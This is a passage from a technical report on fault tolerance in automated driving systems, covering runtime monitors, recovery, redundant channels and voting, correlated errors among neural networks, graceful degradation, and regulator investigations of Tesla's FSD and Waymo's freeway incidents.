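Another reply is that a monitor does not have to be right every time. If an alarm can only make the vehicle more cautious, a missed error leaves the vehicle no worse off than it would be without a monitor, provided that developers do not accept a weaker network because they have a monitor. A bad monitor does harm through its false alarms, which developers can count in ordinary driving. On this view, the monitor needs no guarantee of its own as long as it tends to fail on different inputs from the network.

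Developers can encourage this by training the monitor on different data and having a separate team develop it. They can also look for situations in which the monitor fails. Cheng and colleagues used a program to find simulated scenarios in which their monitor was wrong, then retrained the monitor on them. On dangerous scenarios that the monitor had previously missed, its F1 score was up to 9.7 percentage points higher than with the best alternative way of choosing scenarios. The F1 score combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct.

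How much a monitor helps depends on how independently it and the network fail. If the network makes one dangerous error per 100 hours of driving and the monitor misses 5% of these errors, one goes undetected about every 2,000 hours. If both learned from the same images and the monitor misses half of the errors, one goes undetected about every 200 hours. To measure how many errors the monitor misses, developers have to test it on dangerous errors the network has made, and collecting 100 of them at this rate takes about 10,000 hours of driving.

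## Recovery and redundancy: trying again or switching to another channel

After a monitor raises an alarm, the ADS still needs a usable output. It can run the failed component again, which ISO 26262 calls static recovery, or use the output of another component that does the same job, which is redundancy. If the new output is correct, the vehicle can continue as before.

### Forms of static recovery

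The 2011 edition of ISO 26262 gives four examples of static recovery: repetition, backward recovery, forward recovery and recovery blocks.

Repetition means running the same calculation again on the same input. If the checksums on a matrix product disagree, the program multiplies the matrices again and accepts the new result if its checksums match. This may take only a few milliseconds, so it usually finishes before the next camera frame arrives.

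Backward recovery returns the software to a state saved before the error. Suppose the tracking software, which follows road users from frame to frame, saves its list of objects every 100 milliseconds and then crashes. After a restart of 200 milliseconds, it loads the last list, which is up to 300 milliseconds old. A vehicle at 30 meters per second has moved up to 9 meters in that time, so the software has to update every position before using the list. *Fail-Operational Strategies for Highly-Integrated Automotive ECUs* (Schorn, 2021) describes an arrangement in which one component detects the error, another blocks the faulty output, and a checkpoint memory restores the last healthy state. Some designs restart the entire computer, which works only if no critical task misses its deadline during the restart.

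Forward recovery creates a new valid state. If the vehicle's estimated position has drifted into a field beside the road, the positions saved over the last few seconds are wrong too. The software discards them and computes a new position from a satellite signal and the visible lane markings.

A recovery block combines a main routine, an acceptance test and an alternative routine. The software saves its state, runs the main routine and tests the result. If the test fails, it restores the saved state and runs the alternative, whose result must pass the same test. The idea dates from the 1970s, and *Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019) cites Brian Randell's 1975 work for recovery in general.

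For example, a learned planner might propose a swerve with a radius of 50 meters at 20 meters per second. The sideways acceleration would be 20²/50 = 8 meters per second squared, but the test allows only 4. The software then runs a programmed planner that brakes within the lane. If the learned planner takes 60 milliseconds, the programmed planner takes 25 and each test takes 5, the worst case is 60 + 5 + 25 + 5 = 95 milliseconds, which just fits into a 100-millisecond planning cycle.

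An acceptance test can also check the path against the list of detected objects, but like a monitor that reads only this list, it cannot account for a pedestrian the perception network missed.

### Repeating a network's calculation

Repeating a computation helps only if the cause of the error is gone by the second run. A voltage dip that disturbed one multiplication has passed a millisecond later. A flipped bit in a stored weight remains, so the software has to reload the weights before repeating the computation.

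A network that misclassifies a pedestrian on intact hardware will misclassify the same image again, because the same weights and input give the same result. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) confirmed that its networks gave reproducible outputs, then skipped the planned comparison of two identical networks because a voter would only have compared equal values. Salay and Czarnecki place static recovery in the platform that runs the network. The platform can restart a crashed network, but it cannot correct a wrong answer.

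Running the network on a new camera frame is more promising, because the input has changed. Suppose a network misses a certain pedestrian in 10% of frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in three given consecutive frames would be 0.1%. If each miss instead had a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance would be 0.1 × 0.9² = 8.1%. Waiting for two more frames takes 67 milliseconds at 30 frames a second, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels about 0.9 meters.

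A new frame therefore helps against causes that pass quickly, such as a wiper blade in front of the lens or a lamppost that briefly hides the pedestrian. It does little when the sun stays low or when the object looks unlike anything in the training data. Getting closer can also help, since a pedestrian 20 meters away is twice as tall in the image as one 40 meters away. But a vehicle at 50 km/h that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 meters per second squared needs 23 meters to stop, so it could not stop in time for a pedestrian first detected at 20 meters.

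### Arrangements with several channels

Both homogeneous redundancy (copies of one design) and diverse redundancy (different designs) can use several arrangements.

| Arrangement | Normal operation | When one channel goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two out of three | A voter passes on the majority's output | The other two outvote it |
| Two out of two | The system acts only while both channels agree | The disagreement reveals an error but not which channel made it |
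| One out of two with diagnostics | One channel drives, the other stands by, and each checks itself | The faulty channel switches itself off and the other takes over |
| Planner and checker | The planner proposes a path and the checker can veto it | After a veto, another component has to supply a path |

Aircraft makers use the two-out-of-three arrangement. Schorn's example is the Boeing 777's flight computer, which also uses dissimilar designs. Carmakers largely avoid this arrangement because of its cost, and they also need it less, because a car can usually reach a safe state faster than an aircraft. A car therefore has to tolerate only one fault at a time, and two channels may be enough.

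In a one-out-of-two system, switching channels takes time. Keeping the standby channel powered down saves energy and reduces wear, but the channel then has to start up. At 30 meters per second, the car would travel 60 meters during a two-second startup. A channel that runs all the time can take over much faster. The standby channel usually detects that the main channel has failed when a regular "I am alive" message stops arriving. If the main channel's network misses a pedestrian, the channel still sends this message on time, so the standby channel does not take over.

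If the planner and its checker run on the same processor core, one defect can disable both. According to *SafeDSE*, the checker covers random hardware faults in the planner's core only if it runs on a different core.

Voting works best on outputs that have a single correct value. Driving often has several good answers. Suppose three planners approach a parked van, and a voter takes the median of steering and speed separately:

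| Planner | Steering | Speed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4° left | 30 km/h | passes on the left |
| B | 4° right | 30 km/h | passes on the right |
| C | straight | 0 km/h | stops behind the van |
| Median | straight | 30 km/h | hits the van |

All three plans are safe, but the vote results in a collision. A voter has to choose one complete plan, or the channels have to agree on a maneuver in advance. Schorn notes that such coordination makes the channels less independent.

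### How common errors limit voting

The formula for the car that brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian also applies to a majority vote. If the channels fail independently and each is wrong with the same probability *p*, it simplifies to:

3*p*² − 2*p*³

For *p* = 1%, this is 0.03%, or about one case in 3,400.

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's errors have a cause common to all three, such as a gap in a shared training set. All three channels are then wrong together 0.1% of the time. The remaining errors, 0.9% per channel, are independent and make the majority vote fail only 0.024% of the time. The total failure rate is about 0.12%, four times as high as with full independence.

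| Share of errors common to all channels | Majority of three wrong | Majority of five wrong |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.51% | 0.50% |
| all | 1% | 1% |

When the channels share a tenth of their errors, adding a fourth and fifth channel reduces the error rate only from 0.12% to 0.10%. Removing common causes would reduce it much more.

### Programs that different people or models wrote

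The classic test of independence is an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes it in detail. Without communicating, twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases. Versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and many of these failures came from a few geometric calculations.

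Eckhardt and Lee had a theoretical explanation. Some inputs are harder than others, and different developers tend to fail on the same hard ones. If *θ*(*x*) is the probability that a newly written version fails on input *x*, two versions fail on the same input with this probability:

E[*θ*²] = *p*² + Var(*θ*)

The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Suppose 1% of traffic scenes are hard, and each version fails in 90% of those but in only 0.1% of the others. Each version is then wrong in about 1% of scenes. Two versions fail together in 0.81% of scenes, compared with 0.01% if their failures were independent. A majority vote of three is wrong in 0.97%, so it is barely better than a single version, even though no developer copied another's mistake.

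Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 tests. In the million cases that followed, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the errors came from weaknesses in the specification.

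Voting still helped: a single program failed 387 times on average, a majority vote of three failed 131 times, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes dividing the gain from voting by the gain expected if failures were independent. For these averages, the ratio is about two thirds. But if failures had been independent, the average trio would have failed less than once in a million cases, so a safety case that assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than 250.

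### Shared errors of neural networks

Neural networks can make the same errors because they share training data, architecture or sensors, rather than because developers misread the same specification. The most detailed recent figures come from language models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compares small classifiers that take the internal values of different models as input. Errors were positively correlated in all 498 comparisons with one type of classifier and in 89% of comparisons with another. Disagreement between two classifiers exposed only about 40% of the more accurate one's errors. At the same rate, comparing two channels in a driving system would miss about 60% of the better channel's errors.

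Making the channels more accurate does not necessarily make them more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

A majority vote can even be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of the questions correctly and the majority vote 84.3%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. When models failed on the same question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Part of the loss probably comes from giving weaker models an equal vote, which vehicle designers could avoid.

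These tests used text, so their exact percentages do not carry over to cameras. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) also found correlated errors among image classifiers, though less widespread than among language models. Its images were small standard photographs, which differ greatly from a camera's view of a street at dusk.

Different types of sensors provide stronger diversity, since direct sunlight that blinds a camera does not affect a radar's distance measurements. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies conditions under which sensors stop being independent. Software can freeze or delay their data before the system combines it. Weather can also interact with wear or a sensor that has shifted in its mount, and the combined symptoms may look like ordinary clutter.

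### Ensembles

Salay and Czarnecki recommend two patterns for parallel redundancy, the ensemble and the safety envelope. An ensemble combines several classifiers. Disagreement among them indicates an error, and their combined answer handles it. The two established methods they name are bagging, which trains each classifier on a different random sample of the training data, and boosting, which trains each new classifier with more emphasis on the examples that earlier ones got wrong.

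In one example, developers train several types of model on the same data to recognize pedestrians, and the models vote. This may correct errors that depend on the type of model. If the data contain no wheelchair users, all the models have the same gap. Training each model on a different data set would probably help more with pedestrians.

The voting rule determines which errors an ensemble reduces. Suppose each of three detectors independently misses a pedestrian 1% of the time and reports a nonexistent one 1% of the time:

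| The system reports a pedestrian if | Missed pedestrians | Nonexistent pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| any detector does | 0.0001% | 2.97% |
| at least two do | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| all three do | 2.97% | 0.0001% |

Voters can also use the networks' confidence. If three networks rate a sign as a stop sign with 90%, 45% and 40% confidence, and as a speed limit with the remainder, a majority vote chooses the speed limit. Averaging chooses the stop sign, with a mean confidence of 58%. However, averaging can also let one network that is wrong with 99% confidence outweigh two less confident networks that are right. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) compares such voting rules and examines which recognition errors could be dangerous.

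Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, calculate how much any voting rule could achieve. They define coverage as the share of objects that at least one detector handles correctly, and certainty as the share that all detectors handle correctly. If two detectors both find a person, only one finds a bicycle and neither finds a dog, coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. The reliability of the combined system lies between these two values. No rule can exceed the coverage, because no vote can recover an object that every detector missed. Developers can therefore compare pairs of detectors on test images before choosing a voting rule. A pair whose certainty is high and whose coverage is barely higher is not worth the computing power.

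### Checkers and safety envelopes

Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* that AI components in highly automated vehicles must either make no errors or have a monitor that detects the errors and intervenes. Pairing a planner with a checker is an example of the second approach. The planner may compare thousands of possible paths, while the checker only has to judge the chosen one. Developers can therefore keep the checker simple enough to build to a high integrity level and develop the planner to a lower one.

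Salay and Czarnecki's safety envelope is such a design, in which a programmed component keeps the car away from obstacles of any kind. With the braking figures used above, the car would need at least 23 meters of free distance at 50 km/h. If the learned planner's output would maintain that speed with an object 20 meters ahead, the programmed component brakes, regardless of how the network has classified the object.

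Salay and Czarnecki aim for a "zero error rate", which depends on an obstacle detector that never fails. A programmed lidar detector can miss a dark tire that reflects little light, and it can mistake a cloud of steam for a wall. With the envelope, the system doesn't need to recognize pedestrians, but it still relies on measurements of the scene.

Two simulation studies have added rules to end-to-end drivers, which are networks that turn sensor data directly into a path or control commands. In *Timed Rule-Based Supervision of an End-to-End Autonomous Parking Policy*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added limits on speed, position and duration to a learned parking system. The rules intervened when the car left the permitted area, braked late or got stuck. Failures fell from 57 to 9 in 384 attempts. This shows that a few readable rules can correct recurring mistakes under favorable conditions.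 Gao and colleagues wrote the rules for failures they had already observed, tested everything in one parking lot, and used the car's exact position from the simulator, which a real car would have to estimate.

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) places five rules between an unchanged driving network and the actuators. It combines throttle and brake into one number, throttle minus brake, so that every rule about speed becomes an upper limit. If the network outputs 0.4, the speed-limit rule allows at most 0.2 and the rule for a pedestrian ahead allows at most −0.8, the lowest value applies and the car brakes hard. The rules get their information about the scene from signals provided by the learned driving software. Developers can add such signals to a network that lacks them, but the signals will still miss a pedestrian who leaves no trace in the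 network's internal values.

### End-to-end drivers with a parallel safety stack

NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software, which runs in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, uses two complete sets of driving software, or stacks. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described them in a January 2026 speech, transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026). One is Alpamayo, an end-to-end driver. Huang conceded that nobody can know Alpamayo is perfectly safe without driving it forever, so NVIDIA spent six or seven years building a traceable "classical" stack to run beside it. Alpamayo drives when a "policy and safety evaluator" computes high confidence that it can handle the situation safely, and otherwise the classical stack drives. Huang did not explain how the evaluator computes this confidence or how quickly it can switch stacks.

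NVIDIA describes the classical stack as safety-certified, with its own perception and planning, which is an advantage over rules that depend on the end-to-end network's signals. Kani also writes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the redundancy covers sensing, planning and execution. Despite its name, the classical stack probably includes learned components, because NVIDIA's safety report describes perception software that combines traditional signal processing with more than 20 neural networks.

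Choosing by confidence differs from voting because, at least in Huang's description, the classical stack cannot override Alpamayo when the evaluator reports high confidence. In an invented example, Alpamayo is wrong in 1% of difficult situations, and the evaluator reports low confidence in 90% of these and in 5% of the situations Alpamayo would have handled correctly. The example also assumes that the classical stack, being simpler, is wrong in 5% of the situations it takes over.

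| What goes wrong | Independent errors | Classical stack wrong in half of Alpamayo's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo is wrong with high confidence | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Alpamayo is wrong, and so is the classical stack after the switch | 0.05% | 0.45% |
| Alpamayo was right, but the evaluator switched to a wrong classical stack | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Total | 0.39% | 0.80% |

If the two stacks err independently, the second stack reduces the error rate from 1% to 0.39%. If the classical stack is also wrong in half of the situations where Alpamayo is wrong, the rate falls only to 0.80%. Needless switches cause a good deal of the remaining error in both cases, so an evaluator that switches too readily can do harm.

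A shared wrong view of the scene would be worse than the table suggests. If glare hides a pedestrian from the cameras and both stacks are relying on them, both plan to drive on. Because the stacks agree, the evaluator has no basis for reporting low confidence. Only a sensor unaffected by the glare could reveal the error, and only if at least one stack gives that sensor enough weight.

Hardware faults are easier to cover. Huang said the car's computer uses two Orin chips. According to NVIDIA's safety report, assessors rate one Orin at ASIL D for systematic faults but only ASIL B for random hardware faults. Two sufficiently independent chips could together meet an ASIL D requirement through decomposition.

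Independent evidence about the CLA is favorable but indirect. Kani reports that Euro NCAP, Europe's vehicle safety assessment program, named the car its best performer of 2025, and that the inspection company TÜV Rheinland completed a safety assessment of DRIVE AV. Euro NCAP tests crash protection and assistance functions such as emergency braking, but not how often both stacks are wrong at once. NVIDIA classifies the system in the CLA as "Level 2++", which means a driver still supervises it, in effect as a third channel, so the system is not an ADS.

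NVIDIA offers a related arrangement for robotaxis, which have no such driver. Its software, described in June 2026, surrounds end-to-end models with rule-based functions, including separate perception and automatic emergency braking. The review *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) considers such limits during operation probably necessary, but finds that the public evidence on end-to-end driving still consists mainly of benchmark results. Separate benchmark scores for the end-to-end model and the rule-based functions would not show how safe the two are together, because they do not measure how often the rule-based functions also fail when the end-to-end model fails.

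## Graceful degradation: continuing with reduced ability

Sometimes no second channel can do everything the failed one did, and the ADS has to drive with what is left. A vehicle that has lost its long-range radar, for example, may be able to stay on the highway at a lower speed. ISO 26262 lists this response as graceful degradation, a term that engineers use in two senses.

### Dropping functions and restricting the driving

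In Part 6, graceful degradation concerns software. The 2011 edition explains it as prioritizing functions to limit how much failures harm safety. In a hypothetical example, a computer has to run five functions every 100 milliseconds, but it overheats and slows down. In each 100 milliseconds, it can now complete only the work that would normally take 60.

| Priority | Function | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
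| 1 | Collision check and emergency braking | 15 ms |
| 2 | Detection of road users ahead | 30 ms |
| 3 | Lane keeping | 10 ms |
| 4 | Detection of road users beside and behind | 25 ms |
| 5 | Passenger display and ride comfort | 20 ms |

The top three functions take 55 milliseconds and keep running, while the other two stop. Without priorities, all five, including emergency braking, would share the slower processor and finish late.

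Applied to the whole vehicle, graceful degradation means a lower speed, fewer maneuvers or a smaller operational design domain (ODD). For example, if the vehicle can no longer detect traffic beside and behind it, the planning software has to rule out lane changes. If the route later requires one, the vehicle must find another route or end the trip. Developers therefore have to define a driving restriction for every function that the software may drop.

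The vehicle may also have to restrict its driving when the software has not dropped any functions. In fog, for example, it has to slow down even if every program is running normally. ISO 21448 covers this case because nothing has malfunctioned.

### Fail-operational, fail-degraded and fail-safe

Engineers also disagree about what to call a system that continues after a fault. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that some authors call a system fail-operational only if it keeps its full function, while others accept a core function that lasts just long enough to reach a defined state. ISO 26262 does not define the term.

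Their own taxonomy classifies how a system behaves under a particular combination of faults, *f*. It uses a number *o*(*f*), which is 1 if the system is in a safe state and provides its specified function, 0 if it is in a safe state but does not provide that function, and −1 if it is not in a safe state. When *o*(*f*) is 1, the class also depends on whether the system reaches its nominal performance, which is the performance specified for a system without faults.

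| Class | *o*(*f*) | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | 1 | at least nominal |
| Fail-degraded | 1 | below nominal |
| Fail-safe | 0 | the system has stopped its function |
| Fail-unsafe | −1 | the system cannot maintain a safe state |

These definitions settle some cases that look ambiguous, such as an electronic steering system with two motors in which motor A switches itself off after a fault. Motor A is fail-safe because it has stopped in a defined state where it produces no torque. The class of the whole steering system depends on motor B. If the specification requires 60 newton-meters of torque and motor B can supply that alone, the steering is fail-operational. If motor B supplies only 40 but the vehicle can still steer safely, the steering is fail-degraded. If 40 is too little to steer safely, it is fail-unsafe. A manufacturer could turn a fail-degraded system into a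 fail-operational one by lowering the required torque, without changing any parts.

Many combustion engines have a limp-home mode that lets the driver continue at reduced speed after a fault. Stolte and colleagues classify this as fail-degraded, although it might count as fail-operational under the looser definitions. This classification depends on slow driving being safe. That is plausible in a town but doubtful on a highway where trucks approach from behind at twice the speed, so the same mode could be fail-degraded on one road and fail-unsafe on another.

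The hardest case is Safe Halt, an emergency stop function from the German research project UNICAR*agil*. While the vehicle drives normally, the main driving software also computes an emergency path to a stopping place, with a maximum speed for each point along it. Safe Halt monitors this path with its own obstacle detection and lowers the speed where necessary to avoid a collision. If the main software can no longer keep the vehicle safe, a selector switches to the emergency path. For this fault, the main software is fail-unsafe, the selector has to be fail-operational, and Stolte and colleagues classify the ADS as a whole as fail-safe. The ADS is not fail-degraded, even though the vehicle keeps moving for a while, because the vehicle has abandoned its trip.

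The taxonomy is less useful for learned components, since it covers faults and assumes that developers have fully specified the system and accounted for its technical limits. When glare hides a car from a camera network that works as designed, the set of faults is empty, so the system counts as "operational", which is better than any class in the table. The selector in the Safe Halt example has a similar limitation. It selects a path based on subsystem health, so a silent error in perception leaves the vehicle on its normal path.

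Salay and Czarnecki use "graceful degradation" more broadly than the taxonomy does. They apply the term to a monitor that disables a function after an error and brings the system to a safe state, which Stolte and colleagues would call fail-safe.

### Matching speed to sensing range

The most common restriction is a lower speed. A vehicle should be able to stop within the distance over which its sensors reliably detect an obstacle. During the reaction time *t* it travels at its full speed *v*, and then it brakes with deceleration *a*:

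*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

Solving for the speed gives the highest value that a sensing range *d* allows:

*v* = −*at* + √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*)

With a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 5 meters per second squared, this becomes *v* = −5 + √(25 + 10*d*).

| Sensing range | Highest speed | Reaction distance | Braking distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 40 m/s (144 km/h) | 40 m | 160 m |
| 60 m | 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 20 m | 40 m |
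| 37.5 m | 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 15 m | 22.5 m |

Losing 70% of the range, from 200 to 60 meters, only halves the permitted speed, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Slowing down is therefore an effective response to poor visibility. If the road is also wet and the vehicle can brake at only 3 meters per second squared, the limit at 60 meters drops from 20 to about 16 meters per second.

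The calculation fails if the system uses the wrong range. Fog might cut the true range to 60 meters while the software still uses 200 and drives at 40 meters per second. If a stationary truck then appears, the vehicle covers 40 of the 60 meters before it begins to brake. Braking over the remaining 20 meters slows it only to √(40² − 2×5×20) ≈ 37 meters per second, or 135 km/h, before it hits the truck.

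The ADS therefore has to measure its range continuously. It can record how far away it first detects each object, or compare its detections with a map. If the camera normally recognizes a large mapped sign at 150 meters but today recognizes it only at 55, its range has probably shrunk. On an empty road in fog, the ADS has fewer objects to use for these measurements.

A correct measurement can also come too late. Slowing from 40 to 20 meters per second at a gentle 2 meters per second squared takes 10 seconds and 300 meters. If the vehicle begins to slow only when it enters a dense fog bank, it drives most of that distance too fast to stop within its sensor range. It has to detect the fog before entering it or brake much harder, which puts the traffic behind at risk.

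### How a supervisor selects a mode

A supervisor is a program that collects health signals and alarms from the other components and sets the vehicle's operating mode. Its options, from the least drastic to the most drastic, are the methods on ISO's list:

| Response | When it is sufficient | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the data | The system can locate the error | The memory restores a flipped bit |
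| Try again | The cause has passed and there is time | The program repeats a matrix product |
| Switch channels | Another channel can do the whole task | A standby computer takes over |
| Reduce ability | The vehicle can drive safely within tighter limits | The vehicle slows down in fog |
| End the trip | The vehicle cannot safely continue | The vehicle performs a minimal risk maneuver |

The supervisor should choose the least drastic response that is safe and fits into the fault-tolerant time interval. It should make this choice before acting rather than try each response in turn. If restarting the steering software takes 2 seconds and the vehicle could leave its lane after half a second, the supervisor has to switch channels at once and restart the failed one in the background. It may also combine responses. A vehicle steering with its last remaining channel has full performance but no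 backup, so it might slow down and shorten the trip.

Each mode needs an entry condition. Using the formula above, developers could define these modes:

| Mode | Sensing range | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 150 m or more | 34 m/s (122 km/h) |
| Reduced | 60 to 150 m | 20 m/s (72 km/h) |
| Slow | 37.5 to 60 m | 15 m/s (54 km/h) |
| End of trip | below 37.5 m | minimal risk maneuver |

The speed limit in each mode must be set for the shortest sensor range that the mode covers. In normal mode the vehicle may therefore drive at only 34 meters per second, even on a clear day when its sensors reach 200 meters. Developers can add modes so that the vehicle loses less speed, but each added mode needs testing.

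A single threshold between two modes can make the vehicle switch back and forth. If successive range measurements are 153, 149, 152, 147, 151 and 148 meters, a threshold of 150 meters causes five mode changes. The vehicle would repeatedly brake and accelerate, and drivers behind it could not anticipate its speed. Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, which means setting a stricter condition for leaving a restricted mode than for entering it. If the supervisor enters reduced mode below 150 meters and returns to normal only after the range has stayed above 180 meters for 30 seconds, the same measurements cause only one change.

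It also makes sense to enter reduced mode quickly and leave it slowly, because staying too long delays the passengers, while leaving too early can cause a crash. After some faults, the supervisor should not leave reduced mode during the trip. A steering motor that failed and then started working again may have a loose connection, so the restriction should remain until a technician has checked the motor.

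Mild modes also give the supervisor a proportionate response to alarms from monitors of learned components, most of which are false.

The number of cases to test grows quickly with the number of components. If five components can each be normal, reduced or failed, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations. From each combination, any of the five components can change to either of its two other states, which gives 243 × 10 = 2,430 possible changes. With ten components, there are 59,049 combinations. The car industry often limits the work by assuming that only one fault occurs at a time. Stolte and colleagues note that a single combination outside the analysis is enough to invalidate a label such as "fail-operational" for the whole system. They also question whether it is practicable to divide everything that can go wrong in a complex vehicle into distinct faults.

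Developers can reduce the problem by assigning all 243 combinations to a few vehicle modes. A program can then check the assignment, for instance by confirming that losing another component never raises the speed limit, but this doesn't show whether the vehicle drives well in each mode. If the vehicle travels at 54 km/h on a highway, others will overtake it and cut in far more often than usual. Normal driving data probably contains few such situations, so a prediction network trained on it may make more errors in them. The restricted modes therefore need their own training data and tests, even though vehicles rarely enter them.

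### The Simplex pattern for learned components

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed for control systems in the 1990s, applies graceful degradation to a single component. A sophisticated controller operates the system as long as a simple, verified controller could still recover it. The simple controller takes over when the system nears the limits of that recoverable range.

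Salay and Czarnecki's 8-foot rule adapts this pattern to classification. When a trained pedestrian detector has low confidence, anything under 8 feet tall counts as a pedestrian. The ADS then plans its driving more cautiously, because it can predict the path of a rolling ball from physical laws but not the path of a pedestrian, whose intentions it cannot measure.

The drawback is low precision, meaning that most objects the rule classifies as pedestrians are something else. In an invented example, a vehicle passes 50 pedestrians and 950 other objects, 800 of which are under 8 feet tall. The detector has low confidence in its classification of 6 of the pedestrians and 90 of the other objects, 72 of which are under 8 feet. By itself, the detector would misclassify 3 of the uncertain pedestrians and 20 of the other uncertain objects. It also misclassifies one pedestrian with high confidence.

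| Policy | Pedestrians recognized, out of 50 | Other objects treated as pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 46 | 20 |
| Simplex with the 8-foot rule | 49 | 72 |
| Every uncertain object counts as a pedestrian | 49 | 90 |
| The 8-foot rule for all objects | 50 | 800 |

Simplex detects three more pedestrians than the detector alone but adds 52 false ones. On a street with 30 objects per 100 meters, the vehicle would be cautious about two nonexistent pedestrians over that distance, more than the number of real ones. Salay and Czarnecki concede that using the rule for all objects would be unrealistic. They justify it for uncertain objects because it still excludes anything taller than 8 feet, but in the example this height limit removes only 18 of 90 false pedestrians, and the confidence threshold matters more.

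Developers could raise the threshold until the rule also covers the pedestrian the detector misclassified with high confidence, but this would move the result toward the last row of the table. Salay and Czarnecki recommend collecting low-confidence inputs and using them to improve the training data, which can reduce the number of uncertain cases over time.

### Tesla's detection of reduced visibility

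An investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, concerns whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) recognizes when poor visibility has degraded its cameras, which is the weak point of the speed calculation. Despite its name, FSD is a driver assistance system that a driver has to supervise, so it has to warn the driver early enough when it can no longer handle the conditions.

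FSD relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system" for poor visibility. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the current stage of the investigation on March 18, 2026, this system may be defective in an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. In some, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

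Such a late alert is useless because it leaves the driver too little distance to stop. At 30 meters per second, a driver who takes 1 second to react and then brakes at 5 meters per second squared needs 120 meters to stop. The alert therefore has to come at least 4 seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle, and earlier if the driver is not watching the road.

Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes.

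The crashes show that the detection can fail, but not how often. Working out the failure rate would require a count of the cases where visibility was poor and the system warned the driver in time. The number of crashes is also uncertain, because some may have gone unreported due to limitations in Tesla's data, and NHTSA was examining six more incidents.

NHTSA requested much of the missing information from Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated July 2. It wants the maximum distance at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, which is the range needed for the speed calculation. It also wants to know how long the system takes to recognize an obscured area after it first appears, and how long it then takes to issue the alert. Tesla must also list the conditions that the system cannot recognize.

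NHTSA also requested all material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Radar could help measure the cameras' range, since an echo from a vehicle 120 meters ahead that the cameras have not detected is a sign that their range has shrunk. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that conflicting sensors create ambiguity more dangerous than relying on one kind of sensor. That argument has some merit when the software must decide whether to brake hard for a radar echo that may come from a bridge. It is weaker when the software would only lower the speed or give an early warning, because a mistake then does little harm.

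快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives August 12 as Tesla's deadline. It adds that the investigation covers a 2024 change in which Tesla turned the visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. A driver who is not looking at the screen is unlikely to notice a silent alert.

The investigation is in the engineering analysis stage, which typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. It was apparently still open in early December 2026, since *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated article of December 5, treats it as ongoing and mentions no recall. The article also reports that version 15 of FSD, released in November, adjusts its speed differently in bad weather. This would be graceful degradation in the vehicle-level sense, but it too depends on recognizing the bad weather.

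### Waymo's loss of freeway driving

Waymo's robotaxis are automated driving systems, with no driver to warn. In 2026 they repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that were closed for construction. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, gives most of the chronology:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Waymo pauses its freeway rides |
| June | Waymo recalls its vehicles because of the construction zones, and later resumes freeway rides |
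| November 5 | Three vehicles enter an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California |
| November 6 | A vehicle tries to pass police cars that are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 |
| November 11 | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) bars Waymo's driverless vehicles from freeways |
| November 17 | The restriction becomes public, and Waymo pauses freeway rides in its other markets too |

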